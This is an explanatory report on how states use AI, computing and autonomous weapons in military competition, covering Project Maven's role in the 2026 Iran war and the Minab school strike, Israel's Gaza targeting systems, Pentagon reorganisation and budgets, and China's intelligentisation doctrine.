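# AI, Computing and Autonomous Weapons in Military Competition Between States

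## What makes AI, computing and robotic weapons a strategic concern for states?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that otherwise need human judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, translating an intercepted message or planning a route. Armed forces use it to sift intelligence, plan operations and steer weapons, including drones and other uncrewed robots. Governments now treat AI, the computing power it runs on and the weapons it guides as sources of national power. In September 2026 the United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its military drone operations together (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

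A technology is strategic, as the word is used here, if it can shift the balance of power between states, which means changing what a government can defend, threaten or demand. A better rifle sight may decide a firefight without shifting that balance, but the atomic bomb shifted it for every state, including those that never built one. In arms control, "strategic" often has a narrower meaning and refers to long-range nuclear weapons.

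The main argument for treating AI as a strategic technology is that it has so many uses. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They describe it as a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, developed mostly by private companies and research organisations. The engine is not itself a weapon, but it gave armies trucks, tanks and aircraft, and enlarged the economies that paid for those armies.

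Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects military power, nuclear weapons aside, to depend on the capacity to manufacture drones, on AI and its infrastructure, on combat data to train it, and on the political and organisational ability to deploy all of these. He reasons that no human staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day or react fast enough to a mass attack, and that a weapon without a crew can be smaller, cheaper and disposable. He concludes that AI favours major powers over small ones, although other observers drew the opposite lesson from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. The essay advocates Western rearmament, and part of its argument rests on what American forces might have done with drones they did not have. A lead in technology does not by itself produce military power, which is a reason for caution about his thesis. Ferguson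 himself calls the ability to deploy these assets perhaps the most important factor of all, and by his account the United States fought Iran with obsolescent forces despite having the world's leading AI industry.

### Chips, models and machines

These technologies form three layers. The bottom layer is specialised chips and the data centres that house, power and cool them. The processing power they supply is called *compute*. The middle layer is AI models, the software that recognises, predicts and plans. The top layer is machines that act on a model's output, such as drones, ground vehicles, uncrewed boats and missiles.

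Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make them. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. In *training*, the developer feeds the network a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to improve its performance. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. In a model for images, the early layers may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

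Training produces a file of numbers, the *model weights*, which anyone with access can copy like any other file. Running the trained model to get answers or actions is called *inference*. A small model can do this on a chip aboard a drone, but a large one that reads thousands of satellite images needs a data centre. Inference has become more important as developers have found that a model often performs better when it uses more compute to work through a problem before answering. A state therefore needs chips to use AI on a large scale as well as to create it. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights others can download, run and adapt. Developers cannot recall these copies.

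Nearly everything in the two lower layers is *dual use*, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Software that helps a delivery robot avoid a pedestrian can also help a drone find a truck. Civilian electronics overtook military electronics long before the present wave of AI. *Strategic Computing*, a history by Roland and Shiman (2002), quotes an executive at the defence contractor Westinghouse who said that around 1979 no weapon in the American arsenal had electronics as sophisticated as those in video games. The Pentagon set aside $320.5 million over six years to bring its chips up to the commercial standard.

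### Degrees of autonomy

In a weapon, autonomy means the share of finding, choosing and attacking a target that the machine carries out without a person. It comes in degrees:

- **A person approves each attack.** The crew of an American Reaper drone watch its video from a ground station, choose the target and fire the missile themselves.
- **A person can veto.** A Patriot air-defence battery in its automatic mode picks out incoming missiles and launches interceptors unless the operator stops it.
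- **No further human action.** Israel's Harpy, once launched, circles over an area, listens for the emissions of an enemy radar and dives into it.

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Harpy fits this definition. The Patriot is harder to classify, because an operator with only a few seconds to object may not have a real veto. Such disagreements are common throughout the debate. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the American push to put AI into weapons has exposed the lack of any agreed meaning for the term.

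Autonomy and AI are also separate. Israel's Harpy, developed decades ago, can find and attack radars without modern AI because it homes in on the signals they transmit. AI lets a machine identify more kinds of targets, such as a truck under trees or a particular type of ship, and operate in a wider range of conditions.

### The security dilemma, arms control and verification

Suppose one state buys ten thousand drones to guard its coast. The drones could also cross the strait, and the neighbour on the other side cannot be sure of the buyer's intentions, so it buys fifteen thousand of its own. The first state now has good reason to buy more. Both have spent heavily without becoming safer. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the *security dilemma* in 1950. Even when neither state wants a war, measures that one takes for its own defence look threatening to the other, whose response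 then seems to confirm the original fear.

One way for states to limit this competition is *arms control*, which covers agreements that restrict the development, possession or use of weapons. Lamberth and Scharre distinguish several forms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep the underlying technology from spreading. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions prohibit the weapons but not the technology behind them. New START allowed the United States and Russia to keep nuclear weapons but capped their number. Other rules govern only how armies may use a weapon in war. Some arrangements have worked without a binding treaty, or even without a written text.

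No police force enforces such agreements, and states keep them mostly because they fear a reply in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Each party therefore wants to know what the other is doing. *Verification* means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, whereas under the SALT I treaty of 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence. Governments often resist inspection because access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an adversary.

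Whether states agree to limit a weapon depends at least as much on its military value as on whether compliance can be verified. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, but nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons cause far greater suffering. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the unique political usefulness of nuclear arms, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. If they are right, the belief that AI is strategically important makes it harder to limit.

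### An early case: Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

Chips, intelligent software and robotic weapons first came together in a single government plan in October 1983. *Strategic Computing* (1983), from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, laid out the plan as a pyramid. Networks, design tools and chip-making services for researchers formed the base, with microelectronics and new computer designs above them. The next level consisted of what DARPA called intelligent functions: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. Military applications were at the top. According to an article in War on the Rocks, DARPA expected computers thousands of times faster than those of the day to become as critical to the armed forces as traditional weapons.

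The trigger was a civilian project in Japan, an American ally. The Fifth Generation programme, unveiled in the autumn of 1981, aimed to build a new class of computers for AI. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already wanted more money for research he thought was ready to advance. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, he argued that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and might now do the same in AI. According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn's director, Robert Cooper, came to think the Japanese programme posed no major threat but saw in it "a potent political lever" for extracting funds. The argument persuaded Congress, where many members worried more about the prospect of Japanese leadership in computing than about the Soviet Union, and President Reagan's defence build-up supplied the money.

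The plan also made a military case for machines that could adapt on the spot. DARPA described a recent conflict in which one side relied on a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side owned the same radar and had worked out how to beat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon, and the computer kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. Programmers at home needed several days to write a correction and get it to the front. DARPA foresaw "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack. It also noted that commanders worried about the role such systems would play in the transition from peace to war, when the rules for opening fire may change quickly.

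DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. By the end, in 1993, the total cost had reached $1,000,417,775.68. Cooper had insisted on specific applications to give the research a purpose and win over the armed services, and the agency chose one for each service.

The army's project was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled box some four metres long with a video camera. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, at a time when computers managed 30 to 40 million. In its first demonstration, near Denver in May 1985, it followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. Shadows, low sun and dirt on the tarmac interfered with its vision. By 1987 it could average 14 kilometres an hour on a road and had crossed open country on a route it had planned itself, which no autonomous vehicle had done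 before. The army had little interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled it in April 1988, but the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits it with a major advance in outdoor autonomous mobility.

The Pilot's Associate, a DARPA project for the air force, was meant to combine five expert systems that would plan missions, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. It produced some useful components but never became the electronic crew member DARPA wanted.

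The navy's battle management project fared best. DARPA and the navy set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data that reached the real command centre. Serving officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. The navy got two working expert systems for planning and analysis. Roland and Shiman attribute much of the difference between this result and the land vehicle's to users, who backed the naval project from early on but were largely absent from the land vehicle project.

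The programme failed to deliver its central promise, machine intelligence comparable to a person's. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their goals, but computer vision and general-purpose expert systems fell well short. The programme also funded computers that ran many processors in parallel, which found practical uses. It later added DART, logistics software that the American military used in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim that DART alone repaid everything the programme had spent on AI, but they offer no calculation to support it.

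Japan's Fifth Generation project did not help it overtake the United States, whose lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. Strategic Computing was only partly responsible for this outcome. Even some of its supporters have said that the Japanese were taking the wrong approach before the Americans responded.

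## What does AI do for intelligence and military command?

The navy's share of Strategic Computing went into software that helped officers at Pearl Harbor make sense of incoming data. Armed forces now use far larger programs for the same purpose. A *decision-support system* sorts intelligence and proposes targets or plans, while a person still formally makes the decision. The best documented of these systems is the American Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, which would put it near 80,000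 by May 2026.

The Pentagon wanted such a system because its sensors collected more than its analysts could look at. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

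### From sensor to strike

If a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse, the photograph enters Maven along with drone video, radar readings, intercepted communications and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. People decide where to point the sensors and how often to look again. If nobody has looked at a site for years, the newest picture may no longer show what is there.

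An image model searches a photograph for shapes like those in its training examples and draws a yellow box around what it labels a launcher. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The model may label a fuel tanker as a launcher, even with a high confidence score. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an American air force targeting program from 2021 that gave its answers confidence scores of about 90 per cent, but only about 25 per cent of them were right.

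The next step is *fusion*. Maven puts the detection on a map with other information about the same place, such as radio signals, the positions of nearby friendly forces and a database entry that lists the warehouse as a military depot. Analysts once had to collect these items from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Fusion saves that labour, but it can spread an old mistake. If the depot closed ten years ago and nobody changed the entry, the user sees a launcher outside a military depot, and the two items seem to confirm each other.

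When a user selects a launcher as a possible target, Maven uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and missiles that could hit it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that in Iran the system also generated attack plans, including the direction of approach and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Before anyone fires, intelligence officers check the target and military lawyers consider whether the law of war permits the attack. The target must be military, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Staff also consult a *no-strike list* of protected sites such as hospitals and schools. A commander then approves or refuses the attack. Reviewers often work from the same records as the software, which weakens all these checks. They may also accept a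 recommendation because the software has usually been right, which psychologists call *automation bias*.

The user can order the strike from the same screen. A guided missile goes to the coordinates it receives, so its precision does not help if they are wrong. After the strike, analysts carry out a *battle damage assessment*. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* describes three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it damaged. In the third, analysts review all the relevant intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

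Fixed targets usually go through a slower process. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that Central Command has compiled lists of them over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise these lists, and people review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. By this account, the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and an image model may never analyse a barracks that has been on the list for twenty years.

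### How much faster, and with how many people

The largest reported staff saving comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an unnamed official at the agency that analyses American satellite imagery says image models made targeting ten times faster and language models made it a further five times faster.

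The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed. Within 38 days they had struck more than 13,000. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the air force officer Patricia Brennan, collects commanders' statements about the gains. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. In May the head of air force special operations said that warnings of Iranian threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes.

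Most of these figures come from people who run or use the systems, and none of them measures mistakes. CSIS states that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour, but gives no error rates from before and after its introduction. The tenfold comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from software and how much from the aircraft, missiles and prepared target lists available on the first day.

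A higher rate of strikes also doesn't necessarily win a war. By July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

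### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological military force. Iran fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to fetch their children. Some pupils were still waiting when munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound.

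The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as military. The Washington Post (2026) and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) published similar accounts the same day. All three relied on unnamed officials and other people familiar with the inquiry.

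Later reports explain why the old label was still in place. An American official told Associated Press that as early as seven years before the strike, one analyst had identified the building as a school, but the discovery never reached the people who prepare targets. The relevant intelligence systems did not exchange data, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report cited by the technology news site The Decoder. In July three sources told Cohen that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about badly outdated intelligence for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Those warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

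Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that everyone there knew the no-strike list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office's staff, and work on updating the list stopped.

AI's role is disputed. The former officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed people. They thought the compound had probably come from the old lists of fixed sites. They also thought analysts had missed public information about the school and changes visible in satellite images, including new walls and a separate entrance. A program that compares old and new images might have caught those changes, but nobody has said whether reviewers asked for such a check. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

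Other accounts give AI a larger role. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays reports that Maven took the wrong label from a database and passed it on without verification. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that a Pentagon investigation had found AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence to be contributing factors. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

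Both versions could be partly true, since an AI system can pass on a clerical error without correcting it. The evidence for outdated intelligence is much stronger than the evidence for any failure of AI. To show that AI contributed, an investigator would have to establish that the target reached commanders through Maven, and that the software's output or pace led someone to skip a check. The public record doesn't establish either point, so Wan, Tefera and colleagues go beyond the record in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* when they describe the people involved as deferring to an algorithm.

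The Pentagon confirmed in March that it was investigating the school strike, and assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has kept it. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a high-profile strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from failures going back years. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported new demands on 13 July for the findings to be published. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. By contrast, it accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.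 President Trump has said he does not think the United States hit the school, though he later acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

Estimates of the dead vary:

| Origin of the figure | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors on the first day, reported by Associated Press | at least 108 | not stated |
| Iranian state media, reported by Associated Press | 168 | not stated |
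| Iranian state media, reported by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| The Intercept, March | at least 175 | most |
| Airwars, reported by Associated Press in July | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| O'Connor, November | 156 | 120 |

Airwars, a London group that tracks the effects of conflicts, has the best-supported figures, because its researchers spent months identifying 157 of the dead by name. Iran barred most foreign reporters and shut down the internet on the day of the attack, and many of the bodies were unrecognisable. The number 168 has also become a political symbol, and Iran's football team wore it on pins at the World Cup.

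The attack may have been unlawful even if it was an honest mistake. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the Guard's naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target. But attackers must take all feasible precautions to verify their targets, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that American forces' use of outdated intelligence shows they did not.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

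Israel had used AI to propose targets in Gaza well before the war on Iran. Most of what outsiders know comes from the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which interviewed anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, a system called the Gospel recommends buildings to attack, while another, Lavender, scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the two outlets reported that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. The army had reportedly approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong.

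The Israeli army rejected this description. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. The army does acknowledge the Gospel, which it says gives recommendations to a human analyst.

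Part of the disagreement is about words, since ranking people in a database by their links to a group is close to what most readers would call prediction. Another part is about how carefully officers checked the names, which outsiders cannot determine without the army's records. A system that scores people is also harder to check than one that finds equipment, because an analyst can see whether a photograph shows a launcher but has to infer membership of an armed group from things like contacts and movements.

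### Language models in intelligence analysis

Militaries use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for reading and writing. An analyst can ask Maven a question in ordinary language and get an answer drawn from reports and sensor data, along with possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections from image models and look for patterns over time. Maven also has a tool that searches the rules on what the United States may share with foreign partners and helps process requests, which is notoriously slow work. This tool may matter to allies nearly as much as the other uses.

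Anthropic's Claude was the first leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks and supplied Maven's language functions, until a dispute over the terms of use led the government to order its removal. According to a government court brief described in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*, the Pentagon also used Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, in Maven against Iran. Accounts of what the models did there conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and judged in March that language models were far from able to make targeting decisions.

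Even a summary written by a language model can do damage. The model generates text that is likely to fit the request, and that text sometimes includes claims found in none of the sources. It can also omit an important detail, such as the date when someone last checked a building, and a reader who sees only a fluent paragraph has no reason to look for that date.

### Software flaws, espionage and defence

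Spies also collect intelligence by breaking into computers, often through a flaw in the software. For instance, a program may fail to check the length of a message, which lets an intruder overwrite part of its memory. Finding such flaws used to take scarce specialists weeks or months. AI models can now read large amounts of code, pick out suspicious passages and write test attacks to check whether the flaws are real. An intelligence service with good models can find more ways into foreign networks, unless the defenders use the same models to find the flaws in their own software first.

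AI makes it riskier to keep software flaws secret or leave them unrepaired. The US National Security Agency once found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for its own use. The agency's attack tool leaked, and in May 2017 the WannaCry program used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a repair two months earlier, but the victims had not installed it. A government that keeps a flaw secret has to expect a rival to find it too with an AI model, and attackers can use a model to study a published repair and work out what it fixes. Armed forces find it hard to install repairs quickly, because they keep equipment for decades and cannot easily take a ship or an air-defence battery out of service to update it.

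Decision-support systems are themselves worth attacking. An intruder with access to a program like Maven could learn what its users know, or alter a record so that the program supplies false information for a targeting decision.

### Is a person who approves each target in control?

Central Command insists that people make the final decisions, and Palantir's head in Britain has said that it is up to armed forces how they use its software. Critics accept that a person gives approval but doubt that approval always amounts to control. O'Connor quotes Feldstein's warning that mistakes are bound to follow because operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. According to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told reporters that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software come to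 rely on it.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this is not the time spent on each review, because many officers work in parallel and had examined some of the sites years before. Reviewing every target for an hour would take a thousand hours of staff time a day, which would undo much of the reduction in staff that makes these systems attractive.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured deference to computers in a laboratory. They gave students a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those working without one. Many also followed its wrong advice even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. The students were not trained targeting officers and their mistakes could not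 kill anyone, so the study can't be used to estimate error rates in war. But it shows that a person added to a system does not automatically provide an independent check.

Defenders of AI can point out that people also make terrible decisions without it. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Brennan, in The Washington Institute's analysis, accepts the gains in speed and wants analysts who know when to question a machine. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that armed forces risk relying too much on machine outputs and cutting human review short. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, cares less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. He told O'Connor that civilian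 deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that armed forces rarely ask for software that would help prevent these deaths. Palantir has begun to stress civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

More time would help only if reviewers used it to examine new evidence. An officer who spent an hour with the old record of the Minab compound would still have taken it for a military base. Comparing a recent photograph with an older one, or searching the internet, could have exposed the mistake in minutes. If Cohen's sources are right, commanders had been warned that their intelligence was out of date and had the authority to wait.

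## How are the United States, China and other powers organising for this competition?

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war on Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for all the American armed forces (Department of War, 2026). He told every part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to become "AI-first". By this he means redesigning plans and procedures around current AI rather than adding software to old ones.

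He set up seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge brings elite units together with technology firms to try new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for work ranging from planning a campaign to striking a target. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. The two intelligence projects are Open Arsenal, which aims to turn findings about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant, which concerns deterrence. The last two projects give AI models and agents to the department's three million staff. Each project has a single leader, who had six months to arrange a first demonstration.

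Hegseth also changed how the department buys and approves software. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. A new board can waive any requirement that is not set by statute. AI contracts must permit "any lawful use", so suppliers cannot add restrictions of their own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over this issue.

Hegseth judges that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He does not estimate either risk. His officials must measure how fast they deploy AI, how long operational cycles take, how much people use the systems and what the systems contribute to missions. He ordered no separate count of mistakes, although commanders reportedly bypassed warnings to save time before the strike on Minab.

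### A large request and little money

In April the department asked Congress for $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy, about 7 per cent of a total request of $1.45 trillion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the sum as follows:

| Purpose | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems and assuring manufacturers of demand | 16.9 |
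| Defence against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supply network for drones in contested areas | 13.5 |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| Training, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |
| AI infrastructure, mostly government-owned | 46.0 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 |
| Pace-setting projects | 0.5 |

The first five lines add up to a $53.6 billion drone programme, less than a third of which would buy the drones themselves. The $46 billion would pay for shared data centres and containers of computers for use in the field, replacing the scattered clusters of chips that units had bought as they needed them. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists a further $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including drones that fly alongside crewed fighters.

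By early December Congress had approved almost none of the $102.5 billion. The administration had put all of it into a $350 billion package it hoped to pass through *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Republicans offered $60 billion for defence in July and that the Senate did not vote on a plan before the November elections. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, has said the full package is "not going to happen". *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a bill that would move nearly $69 billion from the package into the ordinary budget, with drones among the priorities.

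The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's main drone development body, has the most to lose if the requested money is not approved. It received $226 million in fiscal 2026 and requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Only $1 billion of this was in the ordinary budget request. The group's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, warned in Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026) that it would lose momentum without new money. The 2027 figure is a request, so it does not prove an all-out American effort, but even the $1 billion alone would be a fourfold rise.

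### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the new command on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Quantico marine base. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as space. The last addition was Space Command in 2019 (Reuters, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). An officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime, will lead the new command.

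The command is meant to get autonomous and robotic equipment into use quickly across all the services. Hegseth promised it "service-like authorities", meaning the powers to buy equipment and develop personnel normally held by the army, navy and air force. Special Operations Command has had similar powers since the 1980s. According to Vincent, Hegseth said Ukraine owed its success to a system built for adaptation rather than to any one type of drone. He wants operators and engineers to modify weapons together, close to the front, and has ordered new career paths for specialists in autonomy.

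The command is supposed to bring together efforts that the Pentagon has already reorganised several times. Under President Biden, the Replicator programme set out to buy thousands of cheap, expendable drones, mainly for the Pacific. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later absorbed it. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth placed that group, along with a task force for defence against drones, under a single manager for uncrewed systems. In the memo creating the post, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), he conceded that the United States had been slow to field such systems at scale. About three weeks earlier, the Senate Armed Services Committee had advanced its own plan for a four-star robotics command, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*.

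The work will remain divided even with the new headquarters. The army created its own autonomy command on 2 October (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*), and each of the other services will also set up a component. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, is building a separate regional body with nearly the same name.

The timetable is in a one-page memo of 30 November by Owen West, a former marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. The two men run Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists their deadlines:

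- **4 December 2026:** send guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics careers.
- **31 December 2026:** consult Congress on the command's powers.
- **7 January 2027:** send the president a nominee for commander.
- **1 October 2027:** begin initial operations.

West and Strasiser give the command the task of "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. Marks described the opposite case, in which a $100,000 enemy drone attacks a $2 billion ship.

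A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress does not pass it, the memo calls for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. The start-up money was to come from the reconciliation bill, which has stalled (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). The headquarters could therefore open on time with only delegated powers and very little money.

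### China's doctrine and what its army buys

Chinese planners divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplies engines and armour, "informatisation" links forces through digital networks, and "intelligentisation" adds AI to sensing, command and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised war as "on the horizon", and in 2020 Communist Party leaders called for all three stages to advance together.

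*Intelligentised warfare* is a theory of how to defeat an enemy as well as a list of equipment to acquire. Chinese military writers treat an opposing force as a system held together by data. They argue that a commander who can find the few radars, relays and headquarters on which the rest depends can paralyse the force without destroying most of it. AI would search sensor data for these weak points, match them with weapons and keep doing so faster than the enemy can repair the damage. They also expect large numbers of uncrewed machines and operations to confuse enemy decision-makers. To support this approach, China dissolved its Strategic Support Force in April 2024 and created an Information Support Force to run military networks.

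*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of making civilian companies, universities and laboratories useful to the armed forces, and military research useful to the economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and began chairing a new commission for it in 2017. Chinese law obliges firms to assist state intelligence work, but the army still has to find suppliers, clear them for secret work and pay them. Western officials often describe the policy, inaccurately, as giving the army automatic access to any Chinese firm's technology.

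In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used procurement notices to examine 343 AI contracts from 2020 for China's People's Liberation Army. Most suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. The contracts covered work including intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance and target recognition. The study estimated that the army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

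Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards to about 1,560 organisations from 2023 and 2024. Roughly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that had won at least two awards reported no state ownership, but the top winners were still state-owned arms groups and research institutes. Fusion is therefore real but partial, with many young private firms taking part while older state organisations remain central.

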